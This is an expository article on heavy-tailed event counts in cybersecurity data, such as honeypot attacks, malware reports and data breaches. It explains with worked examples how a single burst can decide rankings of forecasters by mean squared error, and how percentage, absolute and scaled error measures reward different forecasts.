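# Heavy-tailed event counts in security data: why extreme bursts break mean-squared-error comparisons of forecasters

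## Event counts in security data and how forecasts of them are scored

An event count is the number of events recorded in a fixed period, such as the attacks that reach a server in an hour or the incidents a security team logs in a week. Organizations forecast these counts to decide how many analysts they need and where to place their sensors. Researchers compare forecasting methods by running them on past data and measuring their errors, often with the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecast and actual counts. A burst is a period, or a short run of periods, with counts far above the usual level. The squared error in one such period can exceed the sum of all the others. How often this happens depends on the distribution of the counts, which varies across security datasets.

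Some of the largest counts come from honeypots, decoy computers that offer no real service, so researchers can treat any connection to them as an attack. *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016) describes a network of 166 decoy addresses that, over one 54-day period, received a median of 19,579 attacks an hour and 196,210 in the busiest hour. Intrusion alerts, which automated systems raise when network traffic looks suspicious, are also numerous and include false alarms. Incidents confirmed by a human analyst are much rarer. For *Malware in the future?*, Bakdash, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018) obtained 9,302 confirmed malware reports from a provider that protects US defence networks, about 25 a week over 366 weeks. Counts of newly published software vulnerabilities are similar data, as are monthly deaths in armed conflict, which are zero for most countries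 in most months.

All of these are counts of records, so a change in record-keeping can look like a change in the events themselves. The yearly number of malware reports rose closely in step with the provider's number of customers. Kuypers and Maillart (2018), in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*, studied 60,767 incidents at a large US organization between November 2008 and January 2015 and found that the number of incidents grew faster than exponentially. They attribute the growth to analysts having fewer big incidents to handle and therefore time for small ones. But around November 2012 the organization also began to require a ticket for every event, however minor, which alone would have raised the count.

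### Overdispersion and clustering

The simplest model of a count is the Poisson distribution. It applies when events occur independently and at a constant rate, and it gives the probability of exactly $k$ events as

$$P(N=k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!},$$

where $\lambda$ is the mean. The variance is also $\lambda$. A Poisson series that averages 25 events a week therefore has a standard deviation of 5, and a week with more than 40 events is a rarity.

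In the malware reports, the variance was 15.29 times the mean, which puts the standard deviation near 20. Count data are overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean. The usual model for such data is the negative binomial distribution, which arises when the Poisson rate varies from one period to the next or from one organization to another. Its variance is $\mu+\mu^2/r$, where $\mu$ is the mean and a smaller $r$ means a more variable rate. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (Leslie, 2019) found that the negative binomial fitted the number of intrusions per organization better than the Poisson.

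Counts can be overdispersed without large bursts. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) examined how many US data breaches became public each day over a decade. The Poisson distribution fitted very poorly ($p \approx 8\times10^{-10}$), while the negative binomial fitted very well. Yet most days had no breach, and few had more than two.

Overdispersion does not imply a heavy tail either. Under a negative binomial with the mean and variance of the malware series, the chance of a week with 100 or more reports is about 0.6%, or roughly two weeks in the whole record. Under a Poisson model with the same mean, such a week would be practically impossible. But under the negative binomial, the chance of 200 or more reports is only about one in 90,000. Doubling the threshold cuts the probability by a factor of more than 500 because the tail of this distribution falls off almost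 exponentially. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the same doubling might cut it by a factor of three or four.

Clustering in time, unlike the mean, variance and tail, depends on the order of the counts. Randomly shuffling the weeks of a series removes any clustering but leaves the other three unchanged. Extreme hours cluster in the honeypot data. In the two periods for which Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016) could fit a stable model of the extremes, runs of extreme hours lasted on average about 1.7 hours in one and 3 hours in the other (*Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values*). Extreme hours in the same run are not independent, so three in a row are closer to one piece of evidence about a forecaster than to three.

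At the organization that Kuypers and Maillart studied, an incident that took more than 6 hours of work occurred every 3 days on average, and one that took more than 720 hours occurred every 466 days. The waiting times between these large incidents closely followed an exponential distribution, as expected from a process without memory. This is limited evidence of independence, because the distribution ignores the order of the waiting times, and short waits could still follow short waits. Even so, it suggests that incidents can vary greatly in size while their timing is fairly unremarkable.

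### The tail index

A heavy tail is a distribution in which the probability of very large values falls off slowly, roughly as a power of their size:

$$P(X>x)\approx C\,x^{-\alpha}\quad\text{for large } x.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Doubling $x$ divides the probability by four when $\alpha=2$ but only by two when $\alpha=1$.

The tail index determines which averages exist. For a non-negative quantity the expected value of $X^k$ equals

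$$E[X^k]=k\int_0^\infty x^{k-1}P(X>x)\,dx,$$

and for large $x$ the integrand behaves like $x^{k-1-\alpha}$. The integral is finite only if $\alpha>k$. With $k=1$ this gives the condition for a finite mean, and with $k=2$ the condition for a finite variance.

When $\alpha$ is above 2, the mean and variance are both finite, and their estimates settle down if the record is long enough, which may be very long when $\alpha$ is just above 2. Between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the variance computed from longer and longer records keeps growing, in jumps, as new largest values arrive. Below 1, the mean is infinite too, and the running average never settles. The largest of $n$ independent values grows roughly as $n^{1/\alpha}$, so a record 100 times longer has a maximum about 10 times larger at $\alpha=2$, about 20 times larger at 1.5, and 10,000 times larger at 0.5.

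Real event counts have finite variance because the numbers of computers to attack and people to kill are finite. "Infinite variance" describes the power law fitted to those counts. It matters in practice when the physical limit is far above anything yet observed, so that the data don't show where the growth will stop.

Few direct estimates of the tail index exist for event counts themselves. Papers on extreme values often report a shape parameter equal to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. For the honeypot's hourly attacks, Zhan and colleagues estimated this parameter at 0.36 in one period and 0.16 in another, which correspond to tail indices of about 2.8 and 6.3. Both are above 2, which suggests that even these very spiky counts have a finite variance. However, the estimates are based on only 130 and 96 extreme hours, and no single unchanging tail fitted the data in the other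 three periods.

### The size of a loss and the number of events

Much of the evidence for heavy tails in security concerns how large each event is rather than how many events occur. Kuypers and Maillart's incident record, for example, lists the hours of work that each incident required. The 100 largest incidents, fewer than 0.2% of the total, took about 25% of all the effort. In one half-year period, 3,355 incidents required 11,774 hours, and one of them took 2,762 of those hours. Overall, the tail index of the effort was about 1.5, which means a finite mean and an infinite variance.

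That figure changed over the six years as the tail became lighter, partly because the organization encrypted its laptops' disks. Before encryption, a few lost or stolen devices with sensitive contents accounted for 45% of all the time spent on lost devices. Those outliers disappeared after encryption, so a tail index estimated from the earlier years would have described the later years poorly.

Financial losses and leaked records have heavier tails still. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated tail indices from three databases: Advisen, a commercial collection of cyber incidents; SAS OpRisk, which lists publicly reported operational losses above $100,000; and the chronology of data breaches kept by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They separated malicious events from negligent ones, such as accidental disclosures. Their preferred estimates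 are these:

| Database and quantity | Type of event | Tail index | 95% interval | Observations in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, financial loss | malicious | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 | 87 |
| Advisen, financial loss | negligent | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 | 34 |
| SAS OpRisk, financial loss | malicious | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 | 67 |
| SAS OpRisk, financial loss | negligent | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 | 43 |
| Advisen, accounts affected | malicious | 0.82 | 0.70–0.95 | 332 |
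| Advisen, accounts affected | negligent | 0.74 | 0.35–1.14 | 27 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, records | malicious | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 | 572 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, records | negligent | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 | 1,218 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have infinite mean and variance in most cases. The infinite variance looks well supported, since every interval in the table lies below 2. The infinite mean is less certain for monetary losses, where three of the four intervals include values above 1 and the tails contain only a few dozen observations. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), an analysis of cyber complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie, finds a finite expected loss instead. Complaints to the police and publicly reported corporate losses are different populations, so both findings may be right.

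Whether the variance of breach sizes appears infinite depends as much on the choice of model as on the choice of data. Edwards and colleagues used an earlier version of the same Privacy Rights Clearinghouse chronology and found that breach sizes, which span eight orders of magnitude, fit a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They call this distribution heavy-tailed, and it can look much like a power law over the observed range, but its mean and variance are finite. The largest breaches in their data also deviated from the fitted line, so the conclusion about variance depends on how one extrapolates from a few enormous cases.

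The same chronology shows most clearly why evidence about sizes does not carry over to counts. Its breach sizes are extremely uneven, but the daily number of breaches is the mild negative binomial series described above. Forecasting next month's breaches is therefore a very different problem from forecasting next month's leaked records, even when both forecasts use this chronology.

Whether a count is heavy-tailed often depends on how an event is defined. A breach of 80 million records adds one to a count of breaches and 80 million to a count of records. Honeypot researchers treat each connection as an attack, so one machine guessing passwords can add thousands of attacks to an hour. Similarly, one battle or massacre can add hundreds of deaths to a count of deaths in armed conflict. Counts of records, connections or deaths add up the sizes of underlying episodes, so they are heavy-tailed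 when the episode sizes are.

### From forecasts to a ranking

A point forecast of a count is a single number, such as 30 incidents next week. A distribution forecast assigns a probability to every possible count, so it also gives the probability of a burst. Whole distributions can be scored, but many comparisons in security score only one number from each, usually the mean or median.

To compare forecasting models, researchers split the record in two. They fit each model on the earlier stretch, the fitting period, and judge its forecasts on the later stretch, the test period. They split the record because a flexible enough model can reproduce any past series, including its bursts, without being able to forecast anything. Often, researchers use the model to forecast one period ahead, add the actual count to the data and refit the model, repeating these steps until the test period ends. A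 sensible comparison includes a simple method as a benchmark. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, note that old techniques such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, are robust and less prone to overfitting than complex ones.

Each forecast then receives a score, a number computed from the forecast and the outcome, with lower being better. Write $y_t$ for the count in period $t$, $f_t$ for the forecast, and $n$ for the number of test periods. The mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) are

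$$\text{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n (y_t-f_t)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}},\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n |y_t-f_t|.$$

If the counts in three weeks are 20, 30 and 25 and the forecasts are 22, 27 and 35, the misses are 2, 3 and 10. The MAE is 5, the MSE is about 37.7 and the RMSE is about 6.1. The RMSE is easier to read because it is in the same unit as the counts, but it ranks forecasters over a given test period exactly as the MSE does. Even in this example, which has no burst, the worst week accounts for two thirds of the total absolute error and 88% of the total squared error. Other scores divide each miss by the count and report a percentage.

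The last step is to average each forecaster's scores over the test period, and over all the series if there are many, and rank the forecasters by their averages. With two forecasters, this is equivalent to subtracting one's score from the other's in every period and checking the sign of the average difference. The ranking doesn't show whether a forecaster did slightly better in most weeks or much better in one.

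Squared error also penalizes a forecast that is 50 too low as much as one that is 50 too high. Bakdash and colleagues point out that forecasting too low may be far worse for a team defending critical infrastructure, and they describe the study of other scores for security forecasts as a gap in the research.

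## How one burst decides a mean squared error

Suppose two forecasters predict how many incidents a security team will log each week for a year. The count is 20 in 51 weeks and 1,000 in the remaining week, when there is a burst. In each ordinary week, forecaster A misses by 2 and forecaster B misses by 10. For the burst week, A forecasts 20 and B forecasts 40.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
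| Squared error, 51 ordinary weeks together | 204 | 5,100 |
| Squared error, burst week | 960,400 | 921,600 |
| MSE, all 52 weeks | 18,473 | 17,821 |
| MSE without the burst week | 4 | 100 |
| MAE, all 52 weeks | 20.8 | 28.3 |

B has the lower MSE, although its errors were five times as large as A's in 51 of the 52 weeks. The burst week accounts for 99.98% of A's total squared error and 99.4% of B's. Without that week, A's MSE is one twenty-fifth of B's. A has the lower mean absolute error even with the burst included.

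Neither forecaster predicted the burst. B's forecast was 960 too low, and a team that had staffed for 40 incidents would have been about as overwhelmed as one that had staffed for 20. B would still have had the lower MSE for the year if it had forecast only 23 for that week. A smaller burst would also have been enough. With forecasts of 20 and 40, B has the lower MSE if that week's count is 153 or more.

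### Why the higher forecast wins

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let $a$ and $b$ be two forecasts for the same period and $y$ the count. The score difference under squared error is a difference of two squares, so it factorizes:

$$(y-a)^2-(y-b)^2=(b-a)(2y-a-b).$$

A positive value means $b$ was the better forecast. In the burst week the difference is $20\times1{,}940=38{,}800$ in B's favour. In each ordinary week A is ahead by $100-4=96$, or 4,896 over the 51 weeks. At that rate A would need 405 ordinary weeks, nearly eight years, to make up for one burst.

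If $b$ is the higher forecast, A's squared error exceeds B's whenever the count is above the midpoint of the two forecasts. A burst is far above both, so B has the smaller error, and each additional event in the burst adds $2(b-a)$ to its margin. Under absolute error, B's margin would be $b-a$, which is 20 here, whether the burst reached 100 or 100,000.

The MSE does not depend on why one forecast was higher. B may have read a warning about a new exploit, or may forecast high all the time. Someone who forecast 57 every week, nearly three times the usual count, would have been 37 too high in every ordinary week and still have beaten A, with an MSE of 18,444.

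Random noise in the forecasts can have the same effect. Suppose A's forecasts fall 2 above or 2 below 20 at random, and B's fall 10 above or 10 below. A is then the better forecaster, with the lower expected squared error in every week, including the week of the burst. But in that week B's forecast is as likely to be 30 as 10, and whenever it is 30, B has the lower mean squared error for the year. So B ranks first in half of the years that contain a burst.

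Despite this, researchers typically evaluate forecasting models by mean squared error or similar scores that emphasize average performance, as Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *TailedTS*. Their benchmark consists of hourly page views for about 3 million Wikipedia pages. These counts have a very heavy tail, with roughly 5% of pages receiving over 70% of the views. They also looked at fitting, where the same algebra applies, so minimizing squared error pulls a model's parameters towards any burst in the fitting period. On the busiest pages, models fitted this way did substantially worse. Fitting with scores that grow more slowly for large errors gave consistent improvements.

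### Whether a longer test period helps

In most statistical problems the cure for a fluke is more data. How well that works here depends on the tail. If an error $X$ exceeds $x$ with probability of about $Cx^{-\alpha}$, then

$$P(X^2>x)=P(X>\sqrt{x})\approx C\,x^{-\alpha/2}.$$

Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) point out in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that squaring forecast errors halves their tail index. If the forecasts stay moderate when the counts burst, the errors have the same tail index as the counts. The expected squared error is then finite only if that index is above 2, and the variance of the squared errors is finite only if it is above 4.

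The honeypot counts of Zhan and colleagues have two estimated tail indices, 2.8 and 6.3, which become about 1.4 and 3.1 for the squared errors. At 3.1, halving the uncertainty in the MSE takes the usual four times as much data. At 1.4, the MSE still converges to a finite limit, but slowly. For squared errors with a tail index $k$ between 1 and 2, the typical gap between the average over $n$ periods and its limit shrinks as $n^{-(1-1/k)}$, if the periods are not too dependent on each other. With $k=1.4$, halving the gap takes about 11 times as much data.

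When $k$ is below 1, there is no finite limit to approach, and the largest squared error keeps a substantial share of the total however long the record becomes. Bingham and Teugels proved in 1981, in a result restated by Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, that for independent non-negative terms

$$E\!\left[\frac{\text{sum}}{\text{largest term}}\right]\to\frac{1}{1-k}\qquad(0<k<1).$$

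The formula follows from how many terms come close to the largest. In a long record, the expected number of other terms bigger than a fraction $t$ of the largest is $t^{-k}-1$. With $k=0.75$, that is about 0.7 terms more than half as big as the largest and 4.6 terms more than a tenth as big. Adding up all the other terms by size, and counting the largest as 1, gives

$$1+\int_0^1 t\cdot k\,t^{-k-1}\,dt=1+\frac{k}{1-k}=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

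The formula does not include the number of periods. A longer record contains more ordinary errors, but its largest error is also bigger, by enough to offset them. Nguyen also cites a 1980 result by O'Brien that the largest term's share of the sum shrinks to zero only if the terms have a finite mean.

A value of $k=0.75$ is realistic for some security data. The hours of work per incident that Kuypers and Maillart studied had a tail index of about 1.5, and weekly totals of those hours would have the same index. If forecasts of those totals are scored by MSE, the total squared error can be expected to be only about four times that of the worst week. The worst week's share would fall only once the totals neared their physical limit.

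If both forecasts stay moderate, the score difference has a lighter tail than either squared error. The factorization above shows that the difference grows in proportion to $y$, with no term in $y^2$, so it has the same tail index as the counts. If that index is 1.5, both expected squared errors are infinite, but the expected difference between them is finite. It can therefore make sense to ask which of two forecasters is better even when neither has a finite expected squared error.

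This advantage disappears when a forecast jumps in response to a burst. A forecaster who repeats last week's count misses by 980 when the burst arrives and by 980 again the week after, when everyone else forecasts about 20. The second miss adds the full square of the burst to the score difference, which halves its tail index. Many methods that adapt quickly to recent data will make a similar but smaller second miss.

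### When a mean can be forecast at all

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) take a more radical view in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, arguing that nobody should forecast the mean of a very heavy-tailed quantity because its average settles too slowly. With a tail index of 1 or less, there is no mean to forecast, and between 1 and 2, estimating it can take more observations than anyone has. As a conservative rule of thumb, they treat everything up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. Above 2.5, forecasting becomes feasible and gets easier as the index rises. Cirillo repeats these limits in his part of the review by Petropoulos and colleagues. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a power law with a tail index of about 1.13, whose average needs $10^{14}$ observations to gain as much reliability as the average of normally distributed data gains with 30.

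These limits apply to whatever quantity is being averaged. The honeypot's lower index, 2.8, is just high enough for a reliable mean number of attacks. But an MSE averages squared errors, so by the same rule the counts need a tail index above 5 for the MSE to be reliable, and only the period with an index of 6.3 meets that limit. For the difference in score between moderate forecasts, the limit is 2.5 again.

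A dispute about COVID-19 forecasts shows the limits of the case against point forecasts. Cirillo and Taleb had studied the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics and estimated a tail index of 0.62, which implies an infinite mean. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) replied in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that the attack on point forecasts was a strawman, because serious modellers of skewed data work with the whole predictive distribution. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed with Taleb about point forecasts but added that distributional forecasts are "really hard". The strawman charge has less force when the target is a ranking by MSE, because such a ranking compares single numbers even if the forecasters produced full distributions.

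Ioannidis and colleagues also objected that the 72 best-known outbreaks in history are a badly biased sample, because many thousands of smaller ones went unrecorded.

The missing small outbreaks matter little because Cirillo and Taleb estimated the tail index only from epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. A missing large outbreak would affect that estimate, and Ioannidis and colleagues suggest a candidate, a coronavirus that may have killed over a million people around 1890.

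Others doubt that the mean is infinite. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) finds no evidence for a power law in the same data. Samples simulated from a truncated log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, were indistinguishable from the real death tolls. Corral (2020) notes in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* that if the mean is finite, the largest epidemic's share of the total should tend to zero as the sample grows. But 72 epidemics are too few to show whether it does.

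Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, then argued that whether the mean exists is the wrong thing to worry about. He took the tail index of 0.62 as given and compared eleven ways the power law might end at very large death tolls. All eleven versions have a finite mean, but the mean death toll of epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million across them, compared with 14 million in the data. Too few epidemics reach the sizes at which the versions differ, so the data are not enough to determine which is right.

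I find this the more useful diagnosis for rankings by MSE.

The 52-week example has no heavy tail, because its counts are either 20 or 1,000 and every average is finite. It passes any test based on the tail index, but one week still decides the result because the test period contains only one burst.

Taleb and colleagues accept that one can forecast the probability of passing a given threshold even when one cannot estimate the mean. Miotto and Altmann (2014), in *Predictability of extreme events in social media*, recommend such yes-or-no forecasts for heavy-tailed data because every case above the threshold counts as one event, whatever its size. Taleb and colleagues consider these forecasts essentially useless for managing risk because they leave out the size.

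### The case for squared error

Size matters to whoever has to pay for the events, and this is the best reason to keep using squared error. For any forecast $f$ of a count $Y$ with finite variance,

$$E[(Y-f)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+(E[Y]-f)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on the forecast $f$, so the expected squared error is lowest when $f$ equals the mean. This makes squared error a consistent score for the mean.

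Means are useful because weekly means add up to the yearly mean. If a burst of 1,000 incidents comes once a year on average, the expected count is about 39 a week, or 2,020 a year. Forecasts of 20 a week add up to 1,040, so a budget based on them would cover about half the work. For budgeting, 39 is the right forecast for every week, even though it is 19 too high in every week except the one with the burst. Gaps like this between the mean and the typical value are common in skewed data. Taleb and colleagues show a log-normal distribution in which 85% of observations fall below the mean.

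There is also an argument for squaring errors if the harm comes from delay, because total waiting time grows with the square of the backlog. Suppose a team can clear $c$ more incidents a week than normally arrive. A backlog of $B$ incidents then takes $B/c$ weeks to clear, and the total time that incidents spend waiting is about $B^2/(2c)$. A shortfall of 980 in one week is therefore far worse than 49 separate shortfalls of 20. The argument does not cover forecasts that are too high, which waste staff time but create no backlog.

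So it is defensible to give bursts a heavy weight, but whether B should have won the comparison depends on how often bursts occur. If B's forecast would also be 20 higher than A's in every future burst, then by the arithmetic above, B has the lower expected squared error when bursts come more often than about once in 405 weeks.

One burst in 52 weeks is too little data to estimate that rate precisely. If weeks are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the weekly probability of a burst runs from about 0.05% to 10%, or from once in 40 years to once in 10 weeks. The expected weekly count could then be anywhere from about 20 to 120, even if every burst were known to bring exactly 1,000 incidents. If bursts came once in ten years, A would be the better forecaster in the long run, but B would have the lower mean squared error in the roughly one year in ten that contained a burst.

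The assumption that B would be higher again is just as uncertain. If the two forecasts differ only by random scatter, B has an even chance of being higher in any one burst. It would be higher in all of ten separate bursts about once in a thousand times.

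## What percentage, absolute and logarithmic errors reward instead

In the 52-week comparison, forecaster B wins on mean squared error and forecaster A wins on mean absolute error, although the forecasts and counts are the same. The winner changes because squared error rewards forecasts of the mean, whereas absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, and the two can be far apart in skewed counts.

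Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the standard definition of a score that fits its question. Let $F$ be the forecaster's distribution for the count $Y$, and let $T(F)$ be some feature of it, such as its mean. A score $S(f,y)$ for a forecast $f$ and an outcome $y$ is consistent for that feature if

$$E_F[S(T(F),Y)]\le E_F[S(f,Y)]$$

for every forecast $f$ and every distribution $F$ under consideration. Forecasters who report the stated feature of their own distribution then cannot expect to do better by reporting anything else.

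### One belief and five best forecasts

Suppose a forecaster believes next week's count will be 10 with probability 0.4, 20 with probability 0.4 and 500 with probability 0.2. She may submit only one number.

Under squared error she should submit the mean, $0.4\times10+0.4\times20+0.2\times500=112$, even though she is certain that the count will not be anywhere near 112.

Under absolute error, the forecaster minimizes her expected error by forecasting the median, 20. As she raises the forecast from 10 to 20, each step of 1 adds 1 to the error with probability 0.4 and removes 1 with probability 0.6, so the expected error falls. Beyond 20, each step adds 1 with probability 0.8 and removes 1 with probability 0.2, so the expected error rises. Her best forecast would still be 20 if the largest possible count were 5,000.

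For a percentage error, raising the forecast by 1 changes the score by $1/y$ instead of 1, so she divides each probability by its count, which gives 0.04, 0.02 and 0.0004. The first exceeds the sum of the other two, so even raising the forecast from 10 to 11 increases the expected error, and the best forecast is 10. Gneiting proves more generally that multiplying a consistent score by a weight $w(y)$ makes it consistent for the same feature of a different distribution, whose probabilities are proportional to $w(y)$ times the original ones.

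If the score is the squared error of $\ln(1+y)$, the best forecast is the mean on that scale, converted back to a count:

$$0.4\ln 11+0.4\ln 21+0.2\ln 501\approx3.420,\qquad e^{3.420}-1\approx29.6.$$

The fifth score is consistent for the 0.9 quantile, the level that the count stays at or below with probability 0.9. Its penalty is 0.9 for each event by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each event by which it is too high. Between 20 and 500, raising the forecast by one event adds $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ to the average penalty and subtracts $0.9\times0.2=0.18$, so she should raise it to 500.

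The same belief can therefore produce forecasts of 10, 20, 29.6, 112 and 500. The next table shows how this spread widens as the tail gets heavier, for a power law that starts at 10, with $P(Y>y)=(10/y)^\alpha$. Dividing its density by $y$ gives another power law with the tail index raised by 1, so the best forecast under percentage error is $10\cdot2^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The logarithmic column uses $\ln y$ without the added 1.

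| Tail index $\alpha$ | Percentage error | Absolute error | Squared log error | Squared error | 0.9 quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 15 | 21.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 30 | 46.4 |
| 1.1 | 13.9 | 18.8 | 24.8 | 110 | 81.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the mean rises more than sevenfold, while the best forecast under percentage error rises by 2.

An uninformed forecast can score better than an informed one when the error measure doesn't match the statistic being reported. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value with a long-run mean of 1. One forecaster knew the process and reported the correct mean every day, and another always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower MSE, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant forecast had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, and a mean percentage error about 18 times lower.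 If the informed forecaster had reported the median of the same distribution, it would have beaten the constant forecast on MAE, with 0.86.

### MAPE and symmetric MAPE

The mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by that period's count:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{|y_t-f_t|}{y_t}.$$

Percentage error is appealing because it makes series of very different sizes comparable. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, recall a re-examination of an early forecasting competition in which 5 of the 1,001 series largely determined the rankings by RMSE. Percentage errors also became popular in business. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 and compiled by Gneiting, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors and no more than 10% used squared errors.

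In the 52-week example, A is 10% off in each ordinary week and 98% off in the burst week, for a MAPE of 11.7%. B is 50% off in ordinary weeks and 96% off in the burst week, for a MAPE of 50.9%. The burst has little effect on either average because a forecast that is too low cannot be more than 100% off. Forecasting zero in a week with 1,000 incidents adds the same 100% error as forecasting 40 in a week with 20.

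Percentage error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high. If the count is 20, a forecast of 100 is 400% off. This is why MAPE favours low forecasts. Forecasting zero every week gives a score of exactly 100%, as long as no count is zero.

A single zero count makes the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) infinite, or undefined if the forecast was also zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows this problem in ordinary data such as monthly sales of a lubricant. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) tests forecasts over 12 periods of simulated series in which events occur in only 30% of periods. The chance that such a test contains no zero is less than one in a million. Most daily counts of data breaches are also zero, so they have the same problem.

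Leaving out periods with zero counts does not solve the problem. If the count is zero with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, the best forecast under a MAPE that skips zeros is 10, ten times the mean, because the metric ignores false alarms in weeks with no events. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a sales-forecasting system, recommends reporting where the denominator is undefined instead of silently inserting an arbitrary constant.

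Symmetric MAPE divides by the average of forecast and outcome:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{|y_t-f_t|}{(y_t+f_t)/2}.$$

Symmetric percentage error limits each period's contribution to 200%, whether the forecast is too high or too low. In the burst week A scores 192% and B 185%, so the burst again makes little difference. Despite its name, the measure penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the count is 20, a forecast of 10 scores 67% and a forecast of 30 scores 40%. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) describes this as a bias in favour of large predictions, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of error measures and their pitfalls, adds that it may suit fields where forecasts that are too low do more harm.

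That bias does not lead forecasters to predict a burst. For the belief of 10, 20 or 500, the best forecast under symmetric MAPE is 20, with an expected score of 64%, slightly better than the 65% for 10. No simple formula gives the best forecast in general, as Kolassa notes in his part of the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, so forecasters have to search for it numerically.

When the actual count is zero, symmetric MAPE gives any forecast above zero an error of 200%, whether the forecast was 0.3 or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the analyst has to choose a value for it. The usual choice is 0%, which rewards forecasters for rounding small expected counts down to exactly zero.

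### Dividing by a total or by past changes

Most of the trouble with percentages comes from dividing period by period. The ratio of totals, known as WAPE or PMAD, divides only once:

$$\text{WAPE}=\frac{\sum_t|y_t-f_t|}{\sum_t y_t}.$$

This equals the MAE divided by the mean count, as *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (2024) points out. On a single series, the mean count is the same for every forecaster, so the ranking is the same as by MAE. In the 52-week example, the counts add up to 2,020. A's absolute errors add up to 1,082 and B's to 1,470, so A scores 53.6% and B scores 72.8%. Weeks with zero events cause no problem, because the denominator is zero only if every count is zero.

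A burst enters both the numerator and the denominator. If the burst had reached 100,000, A would have scored 99.1% and B 99.5%. Their order would be the same, but the percentages would reflect little more than a huge burst that neither forecaster predicted.

With several series, the analyst can divide the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all counts, or compute that ratio for each series and average the results. *Phorecaster365* warns that these are different statistics, and they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose one site logs 100 incidents in the test period and another logs 10,000. Forecaster C's absolute errors add up to 50% of the total count at the small site and 10% at the large one, while forecaster D's add up to 20% and 12%. D has the lower average ratio, 16% against 30%, but C has the lower pooled error, 1,050 incidents against 1,220. Averaging the ratios also restores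 some of MAPE's insensitivity to bursts, because a burst raises the total by which that series' errors are divided.

*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) gives an example with three scenarios, each with predictions for areas of very different sizes. The scenarios rank in opposite orders under MAPE (1.97, 2 and 2.5) and under a score that gives more weight to large areas (18.19, 11.08 and 2.9).

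Hyndman and Koehler proposed another denominator, the average change from one period to the next in the fitting period. If the fitting period has $m$ counts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the mean absolute scaled error is

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m}|x_i-x_{i-1}|}.$$

The denominator of the MASE is the MAE of a naive forecast that always repeats the last count, so a value below 1 means that the forecasts beat the naive method's average error in the fitting period. For seasonal data, the naive forecast repeats the count from the same season one cycle earlier. The MASE can be computed when some counts are zero, and is undefined only if the count never changes during the fitting period. Hyndman and Koehler considered it the best available measure, and it was the only one they tried that they could compute for their three example series.

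On one series the MASE also ranks forecasters as the MAE does. In an average across series, however, each series' weight depends on whether its fitting period contained a burst. Suppose the weekly count in the 52-week example usually changed by 3 from one week to the next in the year before. A's MASE is then 6.9. If that earlier year had contained one burst of the same size, with a rise of 980 and then a fall of 980, the denominator would be 41 instead of 3 and A's MASE would be 0.50. The same forecasts would look fourteen times better, and this series would hardly affect an average over many. Short histories make the denominator imprecise even without bursts. In one of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulated seasonal processes, the denominator's standard deviation was a third of its mean when it was calculated from 12 seasonal changes.

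Forecasting the median minimizes the expected MASE, as it does the expected MAE. It also minimizes the expected ratio of totals when the test period is long enough for the total to be predictable. If more than half of all periods have no events, the median is zero. A forecaster of daily breaches or monthly deaths by country may then score best by always forecasting zero, even though that forecast is useless.

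### Squared error on a logarithmic scale

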